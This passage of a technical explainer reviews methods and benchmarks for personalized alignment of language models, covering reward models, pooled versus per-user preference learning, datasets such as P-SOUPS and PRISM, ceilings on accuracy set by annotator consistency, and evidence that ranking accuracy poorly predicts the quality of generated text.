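# How to evaluate personalized alignment methods: performance, fairness, unintended effects and adaptability together

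## How a language model is fitted to one person's preferences

Personalized alignment adapts a language model's behaviour to an individual user's preferences. Developers usually shape language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response people will pick, and the developers train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Ordinary RLHF makes the same prediction for everybody, while personalized alignment makes a separate one for each person.

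Training one model on everyone's choices can fail some users when people want opposite things from the same answer. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests this with data from ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts for an earlier project. The researchers overwrote the workers' choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. Ordinary training on all ten sets of choices produced a model that wrote longer summaries than before for every user, including the three who wanted shorter ones.

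A second model, which received a marker identifying the person asking, wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues had predicted this, because an empty text is the best one for someone who always picks the shorter text. But no real reader wants an empty summary, so a model can match a person's recorded choices perfectly and still be useless to that person.

### Preference pairs and reward models

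The raw material of all this is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a given user preferred. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x,y), which predicts how much people (or one person) will like the response. Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

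Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that because only the difference matters, scores of 100 and 50 fit a recorded choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. This is a problem with many users, because one person's scores may be on a much larger scale than another's, and nothing in the choices corrects the mismatch.

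Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the user picked A and 1.31 if the user picked B. Researchers then test the model on pairs held out of training and report its ranking accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it scores the user's preferred response higher.

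A pooled model, also called a vanilla or global model, is a reward model or language model trained on everyone's preferences without information about who gave them. Li and colleagues proved that if a pooled reward model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, its predicted probability that one response is preferred to another equals the fraction of people who chose that response. In the experiment with the ten workers, the predicted probability for the longer summary is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. The true probability is 1 for the seven workers and 0 for the other three, so the prediction is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. The minority's error grows as the majority grows, and would be 0.9 at a nine-to-one split. Training then pushes the language model towards higher-scoring responses, so a seven-to-three split in the data can lead it to write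 long summaries nearly every time.

Pooling preferences works no better when users are evenly split. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, one group likes detailed answers and another likes concise ones. The pooled model rates both kinds of answer as equally likely to be preferred, so it has no basis for serving either group.

### Adding the user to the formula

The repair is to let the score depend on who is asking. The reward r(x,y) becomes r(x,y,u), where u stands for the user, and the Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was:

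P(u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(x,A,u) − r(x,B,u))

The reward model can now score a long summary 3 points above a short one for one reader and 3 points below it for another. It then predicts a 95% chance that the first reader prefers the long summary and a 5% chance that the second does. A reward model whose scores depend on the user in this way is a personalized reward model. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) state the goal as finding, for each user, the version of the language model whose responses earn the highest expected reward by that user's score.

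So far, even capable general models still need to be fitted to individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested current reward models on such preferences, and the best, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

In practice, u can be an ID number, a written profile or a handful of past choices. The methods differ mainly in which of these they use and in how much they rely on other users' feedback, which matters a lot because most people leave very little of their own. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods that cover the main families.

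The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each user on only that user's preference pairs. With enough pairs, this should in theory give the best possible fit. But a person with thirty recorded choices gets a model trained on thirty pairs, and the developer has to store a set of weights for every user. A conditional reward model uses fewer resources because all users share it. The developer puts the user's ID number before the prompt, and the model learns from the training data which preferences go with each number.

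Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, keeps one shared model and gives each user a learned embedding, a short list of numbers that enters the model before the prompt. (Dong and colleagues call their version Personalized RM.) The embedding is the sum of a generic part, common to all users, and a personal offset. Training minimizes a weighted mix of two penalties, one computed with the user's embedding and one with the generic embedding, so that the generic part is usable by itself. A new user gets the generic embedding, and so roughly what a pooled model would give, unless a written profile can be added. Another variant builds each user's embedding by combining 10 or 100 shared vectors in different proportions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the reward. It computes a user's score as a weighted sum of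 shared base scores, and ten responses from the user are enough to estimate the weights.

Latent-variable models infer a representation of the user instead of storing an embedding. In Poddar and colleagues' Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an encoder reads a few labelled pairs from one user and produces a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, which represents whatever about the user explains their choices. The reward model then computes r(x,y,z). A new user answers a few questions, between two and eight in the language experiments, and the model needs no retraining. The spread of the distribution also indicates how unsure the system is, so it can pick the most informative question to ask next; in simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions. In one test with two artificial users, one who judged by helpfulness and one by honesty, VPL scored 75% on a set chosen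 for their disagreements, compared with 50% for a pooled model. However, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that with sparse data VPL may leave z unused and fall back to a single reward model for everyone.

Meta-learning trains a model on many small prediction problems so that it can solve a new one from a few examples. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), by Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), does this with a small transformer (the type of neural network that language models use) that is separate from the language model. Each training step takes one group of people and randomly splits its recorded preferences into examples and test items. The transformer receives the examples with their answers and predicts the answers to the test items. After training on enough groups, it can use a few preferences from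 new people to predict their others, without changing any weights. Unlike in ordinary prompting, the examples enter the separate transformer as embeddings and never appear as text in the language model's prompt. GPO was first tested on multiple-choice opinion surveys covering 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, not on open-ended chat. *FSPO* (2025) extended the approach to open-ended answers, using more than a million synthetic preferences as training data.

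In-context personalization leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the user's profile or past choices in the prompt. Dong and colleagues tested a version that searches a user's history for the three pairs most similar to the new prompt, adds them to the prompt, and asks the language model which response this user would prefer. This avoids the expense of training and works from the first conversation, but a prompt has limited room and the model must be able to use the information in it. Adding more information does not necessarily help. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took 152 value profiles from a nationally representative survey and wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. Methods that first selected the values relevant to the question did better than a prompt containing the full profile, and one of these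 methods used only prompting.

### From a score to a response

A reward model only scores text, so a language model needs some way to use those scores when it writes. The oldest way is to train the language model further. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had a language model write summaries, scored each with a reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring summaries more likely. They subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because a model that drifts far enough produces text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Li and colleagues used a personalized form of DPO for the experiment with the ten workers.

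Training a full copy of a language model for each user is expensive, so P-RLHF trains one model that responds to user embeddings. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also avoids this expense. It trains one model per preference, such as concise answers or friendly answers, and averages the weights of the models that match a user's combination of preferences.

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and choose among its responses, a method called best-of-N sampling. The model generates, say, sixteen responses, the personalized reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This takes sixteen times the computation, and it can't produce anything the model would not have written anyway. If all sixteen responses are long, a user who prefers brevity gets the shortest of those long responses.

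The third possibility is to intervene during decoding, while the model is choosing each token (a word or piece of a word). In *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the base model first lists its most probable next tokens. A personalized reward model then scores each candidate, given the text so far and a set of weights for the user's preferences. The system combines the two, in the simplest form by multiplying the base model's probability by e raised to the personal score, then picks a token and repeats the process. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.6 to a token that opens a long explanation and 0.3 to one that opens a short answer, and the personal scores are 0 and 1. The products are 0.6 and about 0.82, so the system starts the short answer. The base model never changes, and a new user needs only new preference weights, but a second model has to run at every step.

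### The datasets

Four datasets come up again and again in this field, and in two of them no human made the choices.

P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset from Jang and colleagues that shares its name with their merging method. GPT-4 annotated it under six instructions that form three opposed pairs: simple enough for a schoolchild or pitched at a PhD student, concise or exhaustive, and friendly or unfriendly. Picking one side of each pair gives eight combinations, which is how Dong and colleagues describe the dataset. However, they list six users in their table, one per instruction, as Li and colleagues also do.

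Reddit TL;DR contains the 64,832 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released from their work on summarization. The researchers trained the labelers to apply a common standard of quality and monitored their agreement, so the data is poorly suited to studying differences in taste.

The Personal-LLM dataset, introduced in *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), is also synthetic. It has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models, and its users are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. *PersonalLLM* does not claim that these mixtures behave like people. Dong and colleagues report eight reward models and treat each as a user. *PAFO* (2026) drew 100 artificial users from the dataset, with 20 samples each.

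*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records disagreement among real people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often on controversial subjects, and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it. Participants averaged about five conversations each, which Dong and colleagues judged too few to model individuals, so they left PRISM out.

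### A comparison across eight methods

Before Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, Reddit TL;DR and Personal-LLM, researchers had mostly tested each method on different data, so nobody could say which worked better. Only three of the eight were designed for personalized preference learning: VPL, GPO and Personalized RM. The others were a separate reward model for each user, the conditional model, the retrieval method, a pooled model, and an existing reward model with no further training.

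The researchers started with Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that is small by present standards. They trained on 1,000 samples, on 10,000, and on a larger set (100,000 for Personal-LLM, 50,000 for P-SOUPS and 35,000 for TL;DR). They also varied the number of passes through the smaller sets, so that a method would not score worse merely because it had trained for fewer steps. They measured only how well the models judge responses, not how well they write them.

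Dong and colleagues argued that average accuracy alone is too narrow a test, and they asked four things of each approach:

1. How accurately does it predict the choices of users it has trained on, and does learning from other people help it beat a separate model for each user?
2. Does it work for minority users, meaning those whose preferences are uncommon in the data, whatever their demographic group? This requires a score for every user as well as the average.
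3. How well does it adapt to a new user who has supplied only 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs?
4. Does fitting the model to one person damage its judgement in general? For this they used RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response in chat, reasoning and safety problems.

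## How much users disagree and how much personalization can gain

Personalization can only help where people want different things, because a pooled model that has learned a preference everyone shares is already right for every user. Before comparing methods on their three datasets, Dong and colleagues therefore looked at how often users disagree, how far each user departs from the majority, and how consistently each user chooses. They used these properties to judge how much a personalized model could gain.

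### How often users disagree

Preference divergence means how often, and how strongly, users disagree about the same pair of responses. Dong and colleagues measure it by the percentage of pairs on which users are not unanimous and the percentage on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. They also calculate each user's agreement with the majority vote, which is how often that user picks the response most users chose. A user who does so less than half the time is a minority user.

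| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% depart from the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Agreement with the majority vote, lowest and highest user | 0.51–0.59 | 0.33–0.93 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Consistency with oneself | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | unknown |

The datasets rank differently on the two percentages. Users disagree about far more pairs in Personal-LLM than in TL;DR, but on most of those Personal-LLM pairs only one or two of the eight users disagree with the rest.

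Both percentages also depend on the number of users. Suppose each person differs from the common choice on one pair in ten, independently of everyone else. Five such people will disagree on about 41% of pairs and eight will disagree on about 57%, even though the eight have no more varied tastes. The 30% threshold has a similar problem, since reaching it takes two dissenters among five or six users and three among eight.

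Users disagree in P-SOUPS because Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4 opposing instructions. If opposed users always chose opposite responses, every vote would split three against three, and each user would match an arbitrary tie-break half the time. The reported agreement of 0.51 to 0.59 is close to that rate.

The TL;DR figures come from a small part of the data, because disagreement can only be measured on pairs that more than one labeler judged. Stiennon and colleagues sent most pairs to a single labeler, and only 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool.

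People with identical tastes can also disagree. Suppose five such people all choose the same summary on 48% of pairs, and see no difference on the other 52% and pick at random. They will disagree about 49% of pairs, split three to two on about a third, and agree with the majority vote 84% of the time. Any two of them will agree on 74% of pairs. The real figures for TL;DR are similar: labelers disagree about 49% of pairs, split three to two on 27%, and agree with the majority 81–87% of the time, and two labelers agree on 72% of pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' training data. So the disagreement in TL;DR could be mostly chance. The researchers' own judgements also suggest this. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Firm differences in taste would probably have survived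 the discussion more often, although people also give way to colleagues.

### The most a pooled model can achieve

A pooled model gives the same answer for every user, so on a pair that splits five users three to two, it can be right for at most 60% of them. It is most accurate when it picks the majority's choice on every pair, so the highest accuracy any pooled model could reach on the users' choices is their average agreement with the majority vote.

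For TL;DR, this limit follows from the percentages in the table. The five users are unanimous on 51% of pairs, split four to one on 22%, and split three to two on 27%, which gives an average of 0.85. For Personal-LLM, the percentages only narrow the limit to between 0.74 and 0.85, because they don't show whether one or two users dissented on a given pair. For P-SOUPS, the limit is between 0.51 and 0.59.

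With so few users, these limits are somewhat too high, because each user's own vote helps decide the majority. Five people choosing at random would agree with their own majority vote 69% of the time. Psychologists face the same problem when they test one model against many people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) therefore calculates two limits, one from the average of all participants and a lower one that leaves out the person whose answers the model has to predict. Leaving out each user's own vote in TL;DR, and counting ties as half, lowers the limit from 0.85 to about 0.77.

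### Self-consistency as a ceiling

A personalized model has a higher accuracy limit, but it can't predict a choice that the user makes at random. Suppose a user could choose between the same two responses many times without remembering earlier answers. Call the response they would pick more often their settled choice, and let q be the probability that they pick it each time. A model that always predicts the settled choice is right with probability q, and no model can do better, because predicting the other response is right with a smaller probability, 1 − q.

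Researchers can't observe q directly, but they can ask the same question twice. The two answers match if the user gives the settled choice both times or the other response both times:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If people repeat 90% of their choices, q is about 0.95. The ceiling on accuracy is higher than the 90% agreement rate because measuring agreement takes two answers from the same person, either of which can differ from their settled choice, while testing a model takes only one.

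This calculation assumes that q is the same for every pair, but some choices are easy and others are close to coin flips. If a user is certain about 80% of pairs and guesses on the other 20%, repeated answers still agree 90% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is now 0.90. In general, the ceiling lies between the rate of agreement and the value from the formula. Participants who remember their first answers will also look more consistent than they are.

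Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements for TL;DR. They cited a rule from psychology that a good questionnaire should have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9, and suggested that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. But Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to different items correlate, and it rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, ten items give an alpha of 0.81 and twenty give 0.90, though no single answer is easier to predict. The correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question would be more relevant, but it isn't a ceiling on accuracy either. For a choice between two equally popular options, a correlation of 0.9 means that 95% of answers match, and the formula then gives a ceiling of about 0.97.

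Another approach changes what the model has to predict. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, which compares predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of with every recorded label. A perfect model could then score 100%, if researchers can work out those stable opinions.

### Gains on the three datasets

Room for personalization is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the best accuracy that a user's own consistency allows. Dong and colleagues define it this way but don't calculate it. The table below gives two estimates, one based on the accuracy of their trained pooled model and the other on users' agreement with the majority vote. Both use a ceiling of 1 for the two synthetic datasets and 0.95 for TL;DR. The 0.95 assumes that the suggested consistency of 0.9 is the rate at which users repeat their choices. The accuracies are from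 the largest training size.

| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Personalized RM | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gain | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Room above the trained pooled model | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Room above the majority vote | 0.41–0.49 | 0.15–0.26 | about 0.10 |

Personalized RM had the highest accuracy on all three datasets. Its largest gain was on P-SOUPS, where users have opposed preferences, so a pooled model's accuracy stays near 50% however much data it gets.

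The study's best-known number also comes from P-SOUPS. Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that performance differs between methods by up to 36% when users strongly disagree. This figure is in percentage points and matches the gap between Personalized RM (0.86) and the conditional model (0.50). Personalized RM leads the pooled model by 37 points and the retrieval method (0.48) by 38. The methods at the bottom of this range all performed at about the level of chance. Personalized RM was only 6 points better than a separate reward model for each user (0.80). The 36 points therefore show how much a developer can lose by choosing a method that fails to learn individual preferences, but they are a poor guide to how much one working method improves on another.

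The conditional model failed even though it received each user's ID, and GPO scored only 0.51. The room for personalization limits how much a method can gain, but a given method may gain nothing. On Personal-LLM, VPL matched the pooled model and the conditional model did slightly worse. On TL;DR, Personalized RM was the only personalized method to beat the pooled model, and the separate models fell 2 points below it.

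### Whether room predicts the gain

Dong and colleagues report that the gains from personalization correlate strongly with the room for it, which they take as confirmation of their framework. This is hard to dispute for P-SOUPS, where both the room and the gain are very large. The result for the other two datasets depends on how one estimates the performance a pooled model can reach.

If the estimate is the accuracy of the trained pooled model, TL;DR has more room than Personal-LLM (0.31 against 0.26) but less than a third of its gain, which contradicts the claim. Using the majority vote instead puts the datasets in the expected order, with P-SOUPS first and TL;DR last. But leaving out each user's own vote would raise the room on TL;DR to about 0.18, which is within the range for Personal-LLM.

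The two estimates differ so much on TL;DR because the trained pooled model is far from the best one possible. It scored 0.64, while siding with the majority would score 0.77 to 0.85. Agreement between labelers in the full training data supports this. They agreed 72% of the time, and the formula for repeated answers, which also works for two different people, implies that the best pooled model should score between 0.72 and 0.83. A better pooled model could therefore gain at least 8 points, and perhaps 20, without any information about users. Training on this data didn't help the pooled model much, since an existing reward model scored 0.65 with no further training.

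The majority vote is a better basis than the trained pooled model's accuracy for estimating how much personalization can gain. The model's accuracy is lowered both by differences between users and by its failure to learn what they have in common, and personalization only addresses the differences. A weak pooled model also makes a personalized method look better than it is. On Personal-LLM, the best possible pooled model might reach 0.85, which would reduce Personalized RM's lead from 14 points to 3.

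Even with the better estimate, three datasets are very few, since two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six by chance. The datasets also differ in ways other than how much room they leave for personalization. For example, the preferences in P-SOUPS are short explicit instructions, which are probably easier to learn than a person's habits in judging summaries. Kang (2026) points out in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that evidence from elsewhere is mixed, with some studies reporting that personalized methods beat pooled ones and others finding that pooled models do as well or better.

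Kang offers a theoretical reason why the amount of disagreement may not be enough to predict the gain. The analysis covers systems that compute each user's score as a weighted sum of shared features and must learn both the features and the weights from people's choices. If no user cares about a feature, the system can't learn about it from their choices. Kang proved that if users' weights vary enough to reveal every feature that could change which response is best, the total reward lost through imperfect recommendations stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of time, for every learning method in a broad class. Two groups of users could therefore disagree about equally many pairs and still differ in how well a system can learn from them.

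### Consistent synthetic users and inconsistent people

Gains are largest on the two synthetic datasets. A user in Personal-LLM always gives the same answer to the same pair, so every disagreement between users is a consistent difference that a model can learn.

If users in P-SOUPS gave their settled choice only 80% of the time when tested, Personalized RM would score 0.72 instead of 0.86, the pooled model would stay at 0.49, and the gain would fall from 37 points to 22. On Personal-LLM, the gain would fall from 14 points to about 8. In general, if users give their settled choice a fraction q of the time, the gain is multiplied by 2q − 1. The real loss would be greater, because the models would also have to learn from inconsistent data.

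GPT-4's labels in P-SOUPS may not be perfectly consistent, and nobody measured how often it would repeat them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that language models' judgements depend on how a question is asked, and recommends checking them against human judgements. If the same is true of the P-SOUPS labels, some of the 14% of choices that Personalized RM got wrong were unpredictable.

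Few researchers have asked people to judge the same responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on stored personal information and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

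An agreement of 68% implies a ceiling on accuracy between 0.68 and 0.80, well below the 0.95 assumed above for TL;DR. This is a rough estimate. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and counting "about the same" answers on the second visit as inconsistent may make the ceiling look too low. But the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, which should be easier to judge consistently than most.

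The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which may already be close to the ceiling even though it is well below 100%. Participants themselves repeated only 73.9% of such preferences, so the ceiling is between 74% and 85%. If the TL;DR labelers were about as consistent, their ceiling would be no higher than the 85% that a pooled model could reach by siding with the majority, and personalization could not improve on that.

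Participants' ratings in PRISM are also sometimes inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A change in rating doesn't always reverse a choice between two responses, so these figures don't directly give a ceiling. However, in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study to which some of the same participants returned, the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials.

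Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the prompt and the response were identical. They judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot, from whatever seemed important, in 14. They argue that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before fitting a model to each one.

But some disagreement is stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three sources of disagreement between annotators: the difficulty of the items, lasting differences between people, and patterns in who agrees with whom. In its case study, lasting differences and patterns of agreement mattered more than ambiguous items. How much of the disagreement a model can learn probably varies a lot with the task, since a casual greeting gives people less to have a preference about than a question of values.

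*Personalized RewardBench* estimates the ceiling on accuracy without asking anyone the same question twice. It reports that Gemini-3-Flash, when given the criteria that define what each user wants, picked the right response 98–99% of the time, compared with 76% for the best reward model. It concludes that the remaining errors come from models' failure to infer what users want, not from noise in the data. This result is good evidence that the benchmark's labels follow from its criteria, but it doesn't show how reliably a real person would apply those criteria to two responses. Repeating questions would measure that, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small subset of items would be informative.

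## Whether predicting a user's choices leads to better responses

The accuracies in the previous section measure how well reward models choose between existing responses. Users benefit only if that accuracy also helps a language model write better responses for them. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found little sign that it does. *Personalized RewardBench* reports, by contrast, that accuracy on its test predicts how useful a reward model will be.

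### Three measures of performance

Ranking accuracy concerns the reward model alone. If y⁺ is the response that user u preferred and y⁻ is the other one, then

ranking accuracy = share of u's held-out pairs with r(x, y⁺, u) > r(x, y⁻, u)

Policy accuracy uses the same pairs but replaces the reward model's score with s, the score that the whole system uses when it writes:

policy accuracy = share of u's held-out pairs with s(x, y⁺, u) > s(x, y⁻, u)

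Rezk and colleagues studied ARGS, a decoding method that resembles PAD and picks the token with the highest log-probability plus weighted reward. Adding these up over a whole response gives

s(x, y, u) = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) + λ · r(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎, u) ]

where π is the language model, yₜ is the token at step t, y₍<t₎ is the text before it, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The two accuracies can differ because the language model has preferences of its own. Suppose the rewards add up to 2 points more for the response the user preferred, but the language model considers that response 20 times less probable, a difference of 3 in log-probability. With λ = 1, the rejected response wins by a point, although the reward model was right.

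Policy accuracy still says nothing about new text. For that, Rezk and colleagues compare what the system writes, G(x,u), with what the user actually wrote for the same prompt, y*:

generation quality = average of similarity(G(x,u), y*) over u's test prompts

Their main measure of similarity is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If a paper is called "Learning to rank with noisy clicks" and the model suggests "Ranking from noisy clicks", the six-word title and the four-word title share two words. The usual form of ROUGE-1 is then 2 × 2 / (6 + 4) = 0.40, although an author might have been happy with either title.

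### From ranking to decoding

Rezk and colleagues tested six personalized methods on three datasets. The methods were PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues; LoRE, which works in a similar way; PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of a few typical preferences; MPU, which gives each user a small network of their own; VPL; and P-DPO, Li and colleagues' personalized form of DPO. For comparison, they also trained two pooled reward models and GenARM, a pooled model designed to score text token by token.

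Each personalized method learned from one set of people and then adapted to new ones. TL;DR had 10 people in the first set, with about 2,100 preferences each, and 31 in the second, with 100 each. PRISM had 1,232 people with about 22 preferences each in the first set, and 139 with about 15 each in the second. The third dataset, Pref-LaMP, had 485 people in the first set and 126 in the second, with about 49 preferences each. All the models were small by present standards. The reward models had 135 million parameters for TL;DR and 500 million for the other datasets, and the language models had from 135 million to 7 billion.

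The table shows the results on TL;DR with the largest language model used there, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

| | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| MPU-Avg (a variant of MPU) | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 55.1 |
| Pooled model | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 62.6 |
| Second pooled model | 38.7 | 62.5 |
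| Language model alone | – | 64.6 |

PAL had the highest ranking accuracy of all, 87.0%, but did not support this kind of decoding.

Rezk and colleagues summarize the relationship between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy with Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger two. A tau of 0.08 means that the measures agree on 54% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Even that agreement depends heavily on LoRE, which did best on both measures. Among the other seven methods in the table, the one with the higher ranking accuracy has the lower policy accuracy in 16 of 21 pairs.

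Some of this comes from how Rezk and colleagues calculated policy accuracy. They chose λ separately for each reward model to maximize policy accuracy on other data, so a poor reward model could end up with little influence. This probably explains why GenARM and the second pooled model have almost the same policy accuracy despite a 15-point gap in ranking accuracy, since the language model's own probabilities decided most comparisons in both cases. The bottom row is also not quite comparable with the rest, because it uses the average log-probability per token. The guided systems use the sum, and summing penalizes longer responses.

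On PRISM, the main pooled model had a ranking accuracy of 77.9%, higher than every personalized reward model (52.8–74.3%). But to save computation, Rezk and colleagues used only one pair from each of the 139 new users, so the margin of error is about 7 points. On the full test set, the main pooled model scored 64.5% and the best personalized model, PReF, scored 62.7%. The second pooled model scored 59.2%, below four of the personalized models. Accuracy therefore depended more on how the researchers built the pooled model than on whether they used personalization.

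Rezk and colleagues also say that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM, reversing the order of the reward models. But VPL beat the pooled model only with the two smaller language models, and by at most 2 points, which is fewer than three of the 139 pairs. Tau on PRISM was between 0.17 and 0.29.

These results are less favourable to personalization than those in the methods' original papers, partly because the data is different. The PReF paper used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini judged each prompt on behalf of exactly 50 simulated users. Real participants rarely saw the same prompts, so PReF has much less overlap to learn from. LoRE's released code also fails to reproduce its published PRISM results.

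One likely reason good rankings don't lead to good decoding is that ARGS has to score unfinished text, while people's recorded preferences are between complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. In practice the scores may be better than that, since *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found, on 50 prompts, that partial scores correlate with the final score, and more strongly as the response gets longer. The scores are still least reliable at the beginning, when the system is choosing what kind of response to write. GenARM's training is meant to solve this problem, but it did no better, which Rezk and colleagues take as a sign that scoring partial text isn't the only difficulty.

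### From decoding to writing

Rezk and colleagues built the Pref-LaMP benchmark from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred response is the paper's real title, and the rejected one is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The "own verdict" column shows how often each reward model scored the text it had guided higher than text the language model wrote without guidance.

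| | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) | Own verdict (%) | ROUGE-1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 85.0 | 69.1 | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt (a variant of LoRE) | 85.0 | 66.5 | 96.3 | 41.1 |
| Second pooled model | 84.7 | 78.4 | 84.4 | 38.9 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 72.1 | 99.8 | 45.2 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3 | 64.0 | 69.9 | 45.9 |
| LoRE | 65.6 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 46.0 |
| MPU | 65.3 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 45.6 |
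| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 48.4 | 37.6 |
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.5 |

Neither ranking accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted the quality of the titles. Across the four language model sizes, tau with ROUGE-1 was between −0.15 and −0.11 for ranking accuracy and between −0.16 and −0.02 for policy accuracy. With only nine reward models, chance alone can produce values up to about 0.5 in either direction, so the data is evidence against a strong positive link but can't exclude a moderate one. The second pooled model had the highest policy accuracy in the table but produced some of the worst titles.

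The pooled model, LoRE and MPU-Avg differ by up to 19 points in ranking accuracy, but their ROUGE-1 scores are within 0.05 of each other at every model size, so the three methods probably produced nearly the same titles. Rezk and colleagues chose λ on this dataset partly by its effect on ROUGE-1, which favours values that give a harmful reward model little influence. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three methods beat unguided writing by 1.6 ROUGE-1 points. The pooled model has no information about individual users, so this gain can't come from personalization.

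A more serious problem is that the rejected title in each preference pair describes a different paper. Someone who has never heard of the author can therefore usually pick the right title, and pooled models do so about 85% of the time. This means ranking accuracy on Pref-LaMP mostly measures the ability to match titles to abstracts. The results show that this ability doesn't lead to better titles, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a reward model that has learned a person's taste would.

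### What overlap with a title can show

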